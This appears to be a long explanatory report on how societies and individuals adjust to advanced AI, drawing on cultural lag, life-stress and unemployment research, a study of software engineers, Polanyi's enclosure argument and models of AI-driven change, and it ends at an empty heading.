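# Deliberately managing social and psychological adjustment to advanced AI

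## What managing the adjustment to AI means

Adjustment to artificial intelligence (AI) is the change in people's institutions, habits, skills, expectations and self-understanding as they come to live with the technology. Examples include a court that rewrites its rules of evidence because anyone can now fake a recording, a teacher who stops setting take-home essays, and a fifty-year-old accountant who begins to wonder what the rest of a career is for. Most adjustment comes from many separate choices, and nobody intends the overall result. Managed adjustment is the part that a government or other organization deliberately plans, steers or paces.

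Planned and unplanned adjustment usually happen together. In Britain, collisions between cars and pedestrians rose and later fell. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall in deaths partly to pedestrians' own caution and partly to speed limits and road safety campaigns. The disagreement is mostly over how much to plan and who should do it, since hardly anyone proposes to plan everything or nothing.

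Managing adjustment to AI can mean changing an existing system as well as preserving it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how ready a society is for advanced AI, notes a tension between coping, which keeps a system's structure and identity, and transformation, which may call for something new. A government is managing translators' adjustment whether it pays them to keep translating or to become nurses.

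### Two neighbouring problems

Managing society's adjustment to AI is a separate task from making AI systems safe. Alignment researchers try to ensure that a system does what its makers intend. Even if they succeed completely, employers can still ask the system to do the work of people they used to pay. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this distinction in 2023 when writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that slowing down may be important to give society time to adapt, even if solving alignment doesn't require it. Some remedies serve both purposes. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, published by Claude's developer Anthropic, favoured having the option to slow or pause the most advanced development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up.

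Adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues use the word, is easy to confuse with managed adjustment. They mean reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Their model is climate policy, where cutting emissions is separate from preparing for the warming that happens anyway. By their definition, a company that delays a release is modifying a capability or its spread, not adapting society to it. Managed adjustment includes both adaptation and such delays, provided that the purpose of the delay is to give people time to adjust.

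Managing adjustment also involves a broader idea of success than the one Bernardi and colleagues use. In a footnote, they grant that adaptation in general includes seizing opportunities, but they set the benefits aside to concentrate on avoiding harm. They barely mention people's inner lives. In another footnote, they imagine workers who lose their jobs to AI and receive more in compensation than they used to earn, which would leave them "(at least financially)" better off. Workers who have more money but don't know what to do with their days have adjusted only financially, and much of the subject of adjustment concerns the rest of their lives.

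Discussions of adjustment also use the word "resilience." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. A society may have this ability before any shock occurs. Adjustment is the change itself, and much of it is a response to slow shifts in what is worth learning or paying for rather than to shocks.

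### Three kinds of measure, and who could take them

Pace measures change how fast, or in what order, companies build or release AI capabilities. A developer might release a weaker system a year ahead of a stronger one, or give a tool that finds software flaws to software maintainers before anyone else. In the narrower sense, pacing means limiting how fast the most capable systems improve, without stopping their development.

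Social measures change institutions such as income support, schooling, retraining and law. Psychological measures aim at people's beliefs, feelings, coping or sense of purpose, for example through counselling or a public campaign that tells school-leavers frankly what the next decade may look like. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) separates technical reskilling, which gives people knowledge of new tasks, from psychological adaptation, which helps them handle uncertainty and rebuild a sense of direction while their work changes. This is why social and psychological measures need separate categories, since a retraining course may teach new tasks yet fail entirely to help people adapt psychologically. Because a good course can also restore someone's confidence, this report classifies each measure by its aim rather than by all its effects.

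Few of those who could manage the adjustment can use all three. AI companies set release dates, which gives them the most direct control over pace but little over anything else. Governments can in principle legislate on nearly everything, but a government with no leading AI company on its soil has little control over pace. Schools and employers decide what people learn and which tasks machines take over. An employer who phases in a new tool over three years is taking a social measure, because the phase-in doesn't change the speed of AI itself. Voluntary bodies such as trade unions, professional associations, charities and churches can retrain members, bargain for them and keep them company. Individuals also manage the adjustment on a small scale when they plan for it instead of reacting to changes as they come.

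### The case of translation

One hypothetical example is AI taking over most of translators' work within two years. This goes beyond what has happened so far, but not absurdly far. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, cites figures from Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Chinese firms now deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs by machine alone and about 40% by machine with a human correcting the draft. The industry's output shrank in 2025, although the official statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. About 6.9 million people still work in the field, and their number is growing by almost 1% a year. Peng thinks the profession's survival is not in question.

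The averages don't show how much some workers have lost. In *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a feature on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), four translators describe their trade since 2020. Written translation that once paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters now commonly pays 150 to 200, or less. AI is only one cause, since the pandemic and the retreat of foreign firms from China also reduced the work available. Beginners are worst off because machines now do the simple, low-paid jobs they used to learn on, and clients give the difficult jobs only to people with years of experience.

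All four have adjusted without anyone managing the process. Anna, who founded a translation company, concentrated on medical work, where clients still want a human involved, and the company's income has steadied. Another translator moved into compliance at a drug company, and a third kept translation as a sideline. Tianyi, who had a gift for interpreting, took a different job and regrets the lost ambition.

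One way to manage the adjustment would be to slow the release of AI systems. In translation, developers might first release a system that drafts for a human translator and only some years later one that delivers finished work without supervision. They could do this by choice or because a government required it. Translation students halfway through a degree would have time to finish or switch, and beginners would keep their simple jobs a little longer. In the meantime, everyone who would have used the cheap translation, such as a patient in a foreign hospital, would have to do without it. A single developer's restraint would also achieve little if a rival released the stronger system anyway.

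Social measures would not change the technology. A government could top up translators' falling incomes, pay for retraining, or subsidise agencies that take on beginners. It could require a named human to take responsibility for every translation used in court. The law also leaves some questions open, and clear answers would help Anna more than a grant would. According to 樊, Peng wants lawmakers to settle whether a text that a person and an AI produced together carries copyright, and who must get permission from the original author.

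None of this would do much for Tianyi, who has a job but has lost a vocation. A psychological measure would have to address that loss directly, perhaps through counselling, groups of former translators, or some way to keep practising the craft without earning a living from it. For people who have not yet chosen a profession, a plain warning before they apply to translation school might do more than comfort afterwards. But it would be odd to offer counselling to someone who cannot pay the rent, because these measures meet different needs and a shortfall in one is hard to make up with another.

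### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist William Ogburn called the underlying problem cultural lag. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, date its first systematic statement to 1922. Ogburn hypothesized that material things such as tools, machines and factories tend to change first, and that the customs, laws and institutions suited to the old things change later, after a period of maladjustment. American settlers, for instance, had more forest than they could use and cleared it freely, and the habit continued after forest was no longer plentiful. Ogburn estimated that serious conservation should have begun in the decades after the Civil War but began only around 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

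Delays sometimes continued even when a remedy was known. By 1884 Germany had a scheme to compensate workers injured in industrial accidents, but American states took decades to follow. Ogburn blamed, among other things, legislatures that met every other year and the fact that one class suffered the accidents while another would have to pay for the reform. He expected lags to accumulate as inventions came faster.

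Ogburn allowed that a society could in principle adjust before a technology arrived, but thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. He also conceded that lag is hard to measure, because whether an old institution still fits is often a matter of opinion, and a proposal for reform does not prove that anything is lagging. The metaphor of lag is biased because it implies that institutions ought to catch up with technology, when a society might also choose to delay the technology.

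In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler extended the argument from institutions to individuals. He used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time, and held that the speed of change has effects of its own, whatever its direction. According to Slaughter's *From future shock to social foresight*, Toffler wanted counselling and "personal stability zones" to help people cope, schools that taught the habit of anticipation, and a technology ombudsman with a system for screening new inventions and blocking them where necessary.

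Little came of Toffler's proposals on the scale he hoped for, though Hawaii did poll its citizens about the futures they expected and wanted, had the resulting scenarios acted out on television, and held a vote. Slaughter credits the book with stirring the social imagination but finds its methods weak compared with its vision. He also objects that Toffler treated change as an outside force, which left shocked individuals to cope with it and overlooked the organisations that produce it.

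With AI, those organisations began to make the argument themselves. In 2023 OpenAI said that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one. From 2024, researchers including Bernardi and colleagues developed a literature on adaptation and resilience, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes efforts in this area as "uneven and largely untested".

In 2026 discussion turned to slowing AI development. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow the most advanced development when needed, so that safety work and society's resilience keep pace. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help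 build the tools that a slowdown would require. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Outside the companies, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind a plan to delay superintelligence, made the same point about preparation in Axios' *First look* (2026).

### AI at the end of 2026

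Managing the adjustment to AI is a practical question because the technology is already capable and widely used. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Anthropic reports, a successor could complete twelve-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. By December 2026 the leading models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI announced a billion active users at the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The effect on jobs looks small by comparison. In a US poll of 1,250 employed adults, described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose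 your jobs right now* (2026), about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had landed roles that AI created and 9% had won promotions connected with it. The poll covered only employed people, so it missed anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another. Still, if the figures are roughly right, most of any disruption has yet to happen, and there is still something to plan for.

### Three questions

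Adjustment to AI may not need deliberate management. People improvised a great deal as they adapted to electricity and the car. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicts that day-to-day life will "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has so much inertia, even though the company expects very rapid progress in AI. That inertia may cushion people against the change, or it may be the lag that Ogburn described, depending on how fast people and institutions can move when they have to.

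Whether management can work depends partly on how well anyone can forecast AI's effects. A plan for translators, for example, needs some forecast of what AI will do to translation and what work will be left for them to move into. If such forecasts aren't good enough, a plan may train people for jobs that vanish next, or hold back a useful tool to prevent a harm that never arrives.

A programme that tries to change what people hope for, or how they feel about losing their work, is much more intrusive than a speed limit, which only governs what drivers do. It is not obvious whether such a programme is legitimate, or who has the right to run one.

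## How fast people can adjust

Much of the argument for managing adjustment to AI assumes that people can absorb only so much change in a given time and suffer when they face more. If that is true, fast change is harmful in itself, and slowing it would help even people who get richer from AI. Otherwise, fast change matters only because it causes particular harms, such as job loss, and a government could concentrate on preventing or repairing those.

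### A limit on how much change people can absorb

In *Future Shock*, Toffler argued that human beings have "discoverable limits" to how much change they can take, and that societies were speeding up change without first finding out where those limits lay. He called the tolerable zone the adaptive range, and held that people grow dull from lack of stimulation below it and lose their ability to cope above it. He offered the theory as a first approximation.

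Toffler proposed a physical mechanism. When something unfamiliar happens, the pupils dilate, the muscles tense and the heart rate changes. If the pressure continues, the glands release hormones that draw on the body's energy reserves. Toffler believed that each response wears the body down a little, whether or not the change is welcome. He cited, for example, Lennart Levi, a stress researcher in Stockholm, who showed young female office workers a different film on each of four nights and measured the stress hormones in their urine. The hormones fell after a bland travel film and rose after a war film and a thriller, but they also rose after a comedy that had the women roaring with laughter.

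Toffler based his argument about the mind on extreme cases. A British soldier fighting behind Japanese lines in Burma fell asleep under machine-gun fire. A girl in Texas climbed through a shop's broken window during a tornado and calmly bought a record. Travellers in a strange country sometimes become confused, then irritable, then apathetic. Toffler saw the same pattern in all these cases. Laboratory experiments had also found that people make more mistakes when they have to process information too fast.

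Such cases show that people have limits, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a new version of a software tool every few months brings people close to those limits. A soldier under fire is also frightened and short of sleep, and the tornado had just wrecked the girl's town. Toffler conceded that there was less direct evidence about too much stimulation than about too little, so his argument depended heavily on one body of research that did cover ordinary lives.

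### Scoring a year of change

In 1967 the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published a scale to measure how much change a person has been through. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes how 394 people rated 42 other life events against marriage, which had an arbitrary value of 500. They rated how much readjustment each event would take, regardless of whether the event was desirable. Holmes and Rahe averaged the ratings for each event and divided the result by ten. A person's score is the sum of the values for the events they experienced in the past year.

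The original values appear in Macmillan's *Stressful Events*. The death of a spouse scores 100, being fired 47, starting or finishing school 26 and moving house 20. A translator who is fired, starts a retraining course and moves somewhere cheaper scores 93. A woman who marries (50) and becomes pregnant (40) scores 90. The totals are close because, according to the theory, any large change makes people rearrange their lives, but few people would expect the two years to feel alike.

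Rahe and a Navy colleague, Ransom Arthur, tested the scale at sea. In August 1967 they gave a questionnaire to about 3,000 sailors on three cruisers about to leave San Diego, and six months later they went through the ships' medical records. According to Toffler, the 10% of men who had experienced the most change in the year before sailing had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% who had experienced the least. He considered this close to proof that change "carries a physiological price tag".

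*Life Change and Illness Studies* (Rahe and Arthur, 1978) reported a correlation of only 0.12 between men's recent life changes and their later illness reports across the Navy studies. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share about 1.4% of their variation. This is compatible with the striking difference Toffler reported between the top and bottom tenths of sailors, because that comparison leaves out the 80% in between, and even a weak trend can look large at its ends.

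The correlation was weak partly because of the records, which counted a sailor with a headache as healthy if he never went to sick bay. Life change was more closely related to the symptoms men noticed (0.30) than to the illnesses they reported. Another team gave everyone scheduled medical examinations and found a correlation of about 0.35, or 12% of the variation, which is probably near the top of the range. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, put the usual correlation at 0.20 to 0.30, which leaves more than 90% of the differences between people unexplained. The link is real but too weak to predict how much change a particular person can take.

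### What the scale leaves out

The scale has problems apart from the size of the link. Johnson and Sarason cite an estimate that 29 of the 42 events on the original questionnaire could be symptoms or results of illness. For example, someone who reports a change in sleeping habits may already be unwell. Sick people may also search their memories harder for events that explain their sickness. A link remained when researchers counted only events outside a person's control, but these problems mean that simple comparisons exaggerate it.

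Research on cancer may illustrate the danger of asking about stressful events after some people already have the disease. *Associations between experience of stressful life events and cancer prevalence in China* found that people reporting two or more stressful events had about three times the odds of having cancer as people reporting none. *Stressful life events and cancer risk* recorded the events first and then followed people for a median of nine years, in which 1,011 of them developed cancer. The number of types of event people had experienced made no difference to their risk. The results may differ because cancer itself can cause stressful events, such as lost income and family strain.

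Whether welcome change does any harm matters most for Toffler's theory, because he thought rapid change was damaging whatever its direction. Johnson and Sarason describe research in which unwelcome events were related to depression, tension and suicidal feelings, while welcome ones had no consistent relationship with any of them. Rahe and Arthur replied that bad events may simply require more readjustment than good ones. A Florida study that Wallace and colleagues describe gives them some support, since the full list of events predicted symptoms of stress better than the unwelcome events alone. The question isn't settled, but this evidence is not enough to support a theory in which a promotion and a bankruptcy use up the same limited capacity to adjust.

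The closest thing to a limit in this research is Rahe's finding that people who scored about 150 tended to stay healthy for the next year, while those who fell ill had typically scored over 300. But in the early studies, about 30% of people with very high scores did not fall ill in the following year. *Stressful life events, personality, and health* (1979) compared the personalities of 86 business executives who had stayed well and 75 who had become sick, all of whom had been through similarly large amounts of stressful change. If there is a limit, it varies so much from person to person that it would be of little use for setting the pace of a technology.

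The scale also counts events in one person's life, whereas Toffler wanted to draw conclusions about how fast a whole society was changing. An office worker whose software changes every month might score only 29, for "change in work responsibilities", while someone in a village where little changes scores 100 if her husband dies.

### Strain that lasts

A better-designed experiment suggests that duration matters more than the amount of change. *Types of stressors* asked volunteers about stress in their lives, gave them cold viruses and recorded who fell ill. Because everyone received a virus, differences in exposure could not explain the results. Severe events that lasted less than a month did not affect the risk of illness, but severe difficulties that lasted a month or more raised it substantially, mostly because of unemployment or underemployment and long-running conflict with family or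 friends.

Long-term unemployment is a problem for the idea of a general limit on change. A man who has been out of work for two years may have had no new events in the past twelve months. He would then score zero on the life-change scale, even though his trouble is that nothing is changing. Spence, Bunn and colleagues (2015) make a related point in *Measuring Life Events and Their Association With Clinical Disorder*. They argue for replacing checklists with interviews because an event's effect on someone depends on its context and on what it means to them.

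### Recovery, and the exception of unemployment

If strain is harmful because it lasts, then the speed of recovery matters, and people often recover well. Rahe and Arthur recall that perforated ulcers rose sharply in London hospitals during the bombing of 1940–41 and fell back to their earlier level once the raids ended. Psychologists have a similar theory about happiness. According to set-point theory, each person has a usual level of satisfaction and drifts back to it after both good and bad events.

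Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener tested the theory on job loss in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004). They used a survey that had followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years, so they could compare the same people over time without relying on memory. Satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then moved back towards its old level. On average it never fully recovered, even after people had found new jobs. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to another spell as people who were unemployed for the first time.

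*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), by the same four researchers, used twenty years of the German survey to study a wider range of events. The results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. But men who stayed unemployed showed little sign of getting used to it. Most of the lasting harm seems to come from being unemployed rather than from being laid off.

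These are averages, and surveys of this kind can't rule out that something else, such as failing health, caused both the unemployment and the unhappiness. They are still much better evidence about adjustment than the life-change scale, and they don't suggest that people are fragile in general. Most people recover from the death of a husband or wife, the event with the highest value on Holmes and Rahe's list. The finding about repeated unemployment is more worrying. The German data give no reason to think that losing a job becomes easier with practice, yet a common hope about AI is that workers will get used to changing occupation every few years.

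### What work provides besides income

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books, and the men in particular drifted through the day and had trouble saying how they had spent it.

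Jahoda later argued that besides providing a living, a job has five effects that aren't why people take one. It structures the day, brings regular contact with people outside the family, involves a person in purposes larger than their own, gives them a status and an identity, and requires them to be active. Even a bad job does most of this. On her account, unemployed people suffer partly because few other institutions in modern societies provide all five so reliably, and an income alone won't replace them. Bernardi and colleagues imagine displaced workers who receive more in compensation than they used to earn, but those workers could still be worse off in all five respects.

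The British psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda underrated poverty. He argued that unemployed people suffer mainly because a lack of money and security stops them from planning their lives, and that they would find their own structure and purpose if they could afford to. If Fryer is right, a generous and dependable income would meet most of their needs, whereas Jahoda's view implies that they would also need something to belong to. Retirement offers some support for Fryer's view, since many retired people are content despite losing much of what Jahoda lists. This may be because they expected to stop working and have a pension and a respected place in society. A forty-year-old replaced by AI would not automatically have any of these.

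### Engineers who kept their jobs

AI has so far changed many more jobs than it has eliminated, so the most direct evidence comes from people who are still employed. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) studied a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it began introducing AI tools in January 2025. The researchers interviewed 21 people for about 50 minutes each, grouped the responses into themes, and presented the findings to 12 of the interviewees, who broadly agreed with them.

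The researchers identified five costs. The first two columns of the table give each cost's name and meaning, and the other columns show how many people in each role mentioned it at least once.

| Cost | What it means | Engineers (10) | Testers (3) | Architects (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | Being unable to tell which skills and habits will stay useful | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
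| Accountability anxiety | Answering for work one didn't produce and may not fully understand | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cognitive load intensification | The extra effort of checking what AI produces | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft identity disruption | Losing the activity that made one an engineer | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meaning and satisfaction erosion | Taking less pride and pleasure in the work | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

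Uncertainty distress is the closest of the five to future shock. New models arrived before people could settle into a way of using the old ones, and one engineer wondered how he could ever establish a consistent routine. The company made this worse by grading AI use on a five-level "maturity" ladder and encouraging staff to climb it, while the rules on what they were allowed to do with AI remained unclear. A test manager thought people were using AI out of fear for their jobs.

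Identity and meaning adjust differently. The engineer who worried about his routine had always thought of himself as someone who writes code. "Now I'm a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code," he told the interviewers. A colleague had been proud of his skill at navigating large programs, which he had worked hard to develop and which now matters little. Neither opposed AI, and Alami and colleagues found little opposition anywhere in the company. Some engineers set aside time to code by hand so they wouldn't lose the ability.

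The differences between roles are informative, even with such small numbers. AI was advancing at the same speed for everyone, yet all ten engineers reported every problem but one, while the three architects reported hardly any. Alami and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how far AI takes over the work in which people exercise their skill. Writing code was the engineers' craft, whereas architects, who design systems, could treat AI as extra help. One architect was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket", though he also complained that AI was taking the fun parts and leaving him a "prompt monkey". All the testers reported uncertainty but none reported a loss of identity, so the two can evidently occur separately.

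These figures show only how many people raised a problem, not how badly it affected them, and the interviewers asked about worries directly. The participants volunteered through the director of the company's AI programme, who was herself one of the 21. All but two had worked in the industry for at least ten years and so had a professional identity to lose. Most importantly for judging how fast people adjust, nobody measured the engineers' wellbeing before the tools arrived or followed it over time, so it is unclear whether they face a lasting loss or will feel fine in two years.

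By contrast, people seem to learn to use AI tools quickly. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* describes an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Those who had it finished about 40% faster, did better work, and were more likely to report using it in their real jobs afterwards. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, those with an AI assistant and two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. These results measure performance rather than distress, but they suggest that people can change how they work faster than their sense of what their work is for.

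### Which version of the premise survives

The evidence doesn't show that people have a general limit on how much change they can handle, at least not one low enough to guide AI policy. Within the range researchers have studied, which includes divorces, promotions and house moves, the amount of change predicts little about who will suffer. People do break down under extreme conditions, and AI might one day change daily life so fast that these studies no longer apply. The answer given in *Future Shock* has not held up well, but the question was a good one, and Slaughter's verdict that the idea of future shock "never became intellectually respectable" is harsh.

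There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that people recover slowly, and sometimes incompletely, from particular losses. It is strongest for unemployment. For people who lose their craft but keep their jobs, the evidence is suggestive, with vivid accounts but no measurements over time.

Speed still matters on this narrower view, but indirectly. If AI displaces workers faster than new positions open up, more of them will be unemployed for long enough to be harmed. If it keeps making their new skills obsolete, they may never be settled for long enough to build a new identity. A slower pace would help only to the extent that people could use the extra time to find new work or a new role. Someone who loses the same job three years later gains three years' pay but may be no better adjusted.

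Toffler could still be right about AI, and a long-term study could show it. Researchers would need to follow workers through several generations of AI tools and separately examine those who kept their jobs, their pay and the parts of the work they valued. If these workers also became more distressed when their tools changed faster, the speed of change would itself be harmful.

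## The case for managing the adjustment

The stronger arguments for managing the adjustment to AI are about institutions: how fast they change, who bears the burden of the change, which early decisions they can undo later, and what other dangers they have to deal with at the same time. The case cannot rest on the idea that people can absorb only a fixed amount of change, because there is no good evidence for it.

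### Enclosure and the rate of change

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the best-known argument about pace in *The Great Transformation* (1944). One of his main examples is enclosure in Tudor England, when lords fenced off open fields and common land and often turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and where farmers kept ploughing it, employment held up and harvests grew. But conversion to pasture destroyed houses and jobs. The wool trade eventually employed people who had lost their land, but cottage industry was only starting to spread in the later 1400s and took about another century to become a feature of the countryside.

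Polanyi's first premise is that a change can be good in the long run and still ruin people who can't wait that long. His second is that the damage depends on the "relative rates of change and adjustment", because people who lose their living need to find another before they lose their homes and health. The third is that governments often can't choose the direction of economic change but can alter its speed. If all three are true, slowing even a beneficial change can be worthwhile. Polanyi believed the Crown did this from the 1490s to the 1640s, by resisting depopulation and relieving its victims, and that England escaped grave damage only for that reason.

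The history is the weak point of this argument. Polanyi concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have seriously obstructed it. Landlords got their own servants onto the juries, and a lord could sometimes avoid a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across the field. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes how the councils of James I and Charles I acted against conversion in districts such as Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, which still changed from corn to pasture in the seventeenth century. Polanyi rightly replies that a policy may slow a trend without stopping it, but his chapter on enclosure doesn't estimate how fast the change would otherwise have gone. Laws that landlords evaded so easily also seem unlikely to have saved the country. If Crown policy did help, the relief may have done more than the delay, which would favour social measures over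 pace measures.

Polanyi also thought that people could count on new jobs appearing only in a market economy, which Tudor England was not. AI is arriving in market economies, so an optimist could accept his account of enclosure and still expect displaced workers to find other work. Polanyi would not have been reassured, because he thought that the Industrial Revolution, which established the market economy, caused far more dislocation than enclosure had. Even if he was wrong about the Tudors, his comparison of rates is useful because it implies that a government can reduce the harm by slowing the change or speeding up the adjustment.

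### A simple model of the lag

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose AI capability, *C*, grows as e^(*rt*), where *t* is time in years and *r* is the growth rate. Institutions have adjusted to a lower level of capability, *A*, and each year they close a fraction *k* of the gap. The unadjusted share, *u*, is the fraction of current capability that institutions have not adjusted to, or (*C* − *A*)/*C*.

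Growth in capability raises *u* and adjustment lowers it. Together they give d*u*/d*t* = *r* − (*r* + *k*)*u*. The share stops changing when *u* = *r*/(*r* + *k*).

Let *r* be 0.7, so that capability roughly doubles every year, and let *k* be 0.2, so that institutions would need about three and a half years to close half the gap if AI stopped improving. The unadjusted share then settles at 78%. The last column of the table gives the age of the AI that institutions have fully adjusted to.

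| Case | *r* | *k* | Unadjusted share | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% | 2.1 |
| AI improves at half the rate | 0.35 | 0.2 | 64% | 2.9 |
| Institutions adjust at twice the rate | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% | 1.4 |
| Both of these changes | 0.35 | 0.4 | 47% | 1.8 |
| AI and adjustment both slow to half the rate | 0.35 | 0.1 | 78% | 4.3 |

Halving the growth rate of AI capability reduces the unadjusted share as much as doubling the speed of adjustment, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Neither change brings the share to zero while capability grows exponentially. If capability instead rose by the same amount every year, the unadjusted share would gradually shrink towards zero.

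The model leaves out a great deal. It treats capability as a single number, although courts have to adjust more to a system that imitates voices than to one that proves theorems. It also assumes that *k* is constant, although a scandal or an election can make institutions adjust faster. And people adjust to how they and others use AI, which may change much more slowly than its capabilities. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports a survey of about 7,000 French firms by the Banque de France, the country's central bank. In early 2026, 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way, and only 31% of those using it had noticed a gain in productivity.

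Above all, AI may raise *k*. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, propose building AI tools that check claims, make forecasts, advise officials and help rivals negotiate. If such tools made *k* rise in proportion to *r*, slowing AI would slow adjustment too and leave the unadjusted share unchanged, as the last row of the table shows. If *k* rose faster than *r*, faster AI progress would reduce that share. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advice to be valuable but think that human thought and institutional timetables will still slow decisions. Better tools also don't automatically make institutions faster. When the paper was written, civil servants doing sensitive work in the US and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public.

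### Adjustments that benefit everyone else

Separate choices may keep *k* low even when everyone wants it to be higher. For example, a law firm that gives AI the simple work on which trainees used to learn could still train beginners, but this costs money now and pays off only years later, possibly for a rival that hires them away. Every firm would rather let the others do the training. Even if no firm makes a foolish decision, they may all be short of senior lawyers in fifteen years.

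The general argument is that adjustment requires many things that also benefit people who didn't pay for them, such as trained workers, reliable ways to prove one's identity, and courts that can deal with faked evidence. Whoever pays for these gets only part of the benefit, so they tend to provide too little. Other adjustments need many people to act together. For example, a digital certificate of someone's skills is of little use until most employers can read it. So individuals and firms acting separately will adjust less than they would all like, unless an institution pays for the shared parts or gets people to agree on them.

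Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, apply this argument to AI with the support of a 23-member coalition. They say that spending on the institutions and skills society needs to absorb AI is a tiny fraction of spending on making AI more capable. Their best example is that AI developers can see which tasks people are handing over to their systems, but the agencies that help unemployed people cannot. Governments designed those agencies for mass layoffs at a single employer, whereas AI tends to take over a few tasks at a time across many employers.

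But a shortage of shared institutions doesn't mean a planner would supply the right ones. Weyl and colleagues themselves recall the "smart cities" of about a decade ago, when coalitions of officials, technologists and planners tried to improve urban life with integrated digital systems. Most struggled to do so, and the experts in such coalitions often can't agree on what problem they are solving. Even a successful scheme can do serious harm. India's digital identity and payments systems brought financial services to hundreds of millions of people, but when the identity checks failed, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions.

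Shared institutions also sometimes grow with little central direction. The US Defense Department paid for the computer network that preceded the internet, but engineers developed its technical standards through an open exchange of proposals that began informally in 1969. The public goods argument is therefore a good case for public money and common standards, but a much weaker one for a single plan for how society should adjust.

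### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments may not be able to correct every mistake later if they let people adjust freely to AI. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress, at recent rates, in less than a decade.

They reach this conclusion by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the number of AI systems working at a given level could grow 25-fold a year. That growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of research. But once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

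Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century's worth of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise that to 10,000-fold to account for delays from experiments and laboratory equipment. Their cautious scenario assumes that developers can no longer use more computing power to train each new model, and that AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own improvement. Research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in that scenario, far more than required. They consider a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not, provided that countries don't agree to slow AI down.

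The margin is enormous, but the allowance for experiments and equipment is a guess. "A century" is also an average across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials remained slow. Such a decade might contain a century of progress by their measure but require much less adjustment from ordinary institutions than a hundred years of change in every field at once.

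"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates why speed would matter with a thought experiment in which everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The example depends on technology speeding up while people do not, because if everything accelerated equally, the same events would just take less time.

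### What cannot wait for better AI

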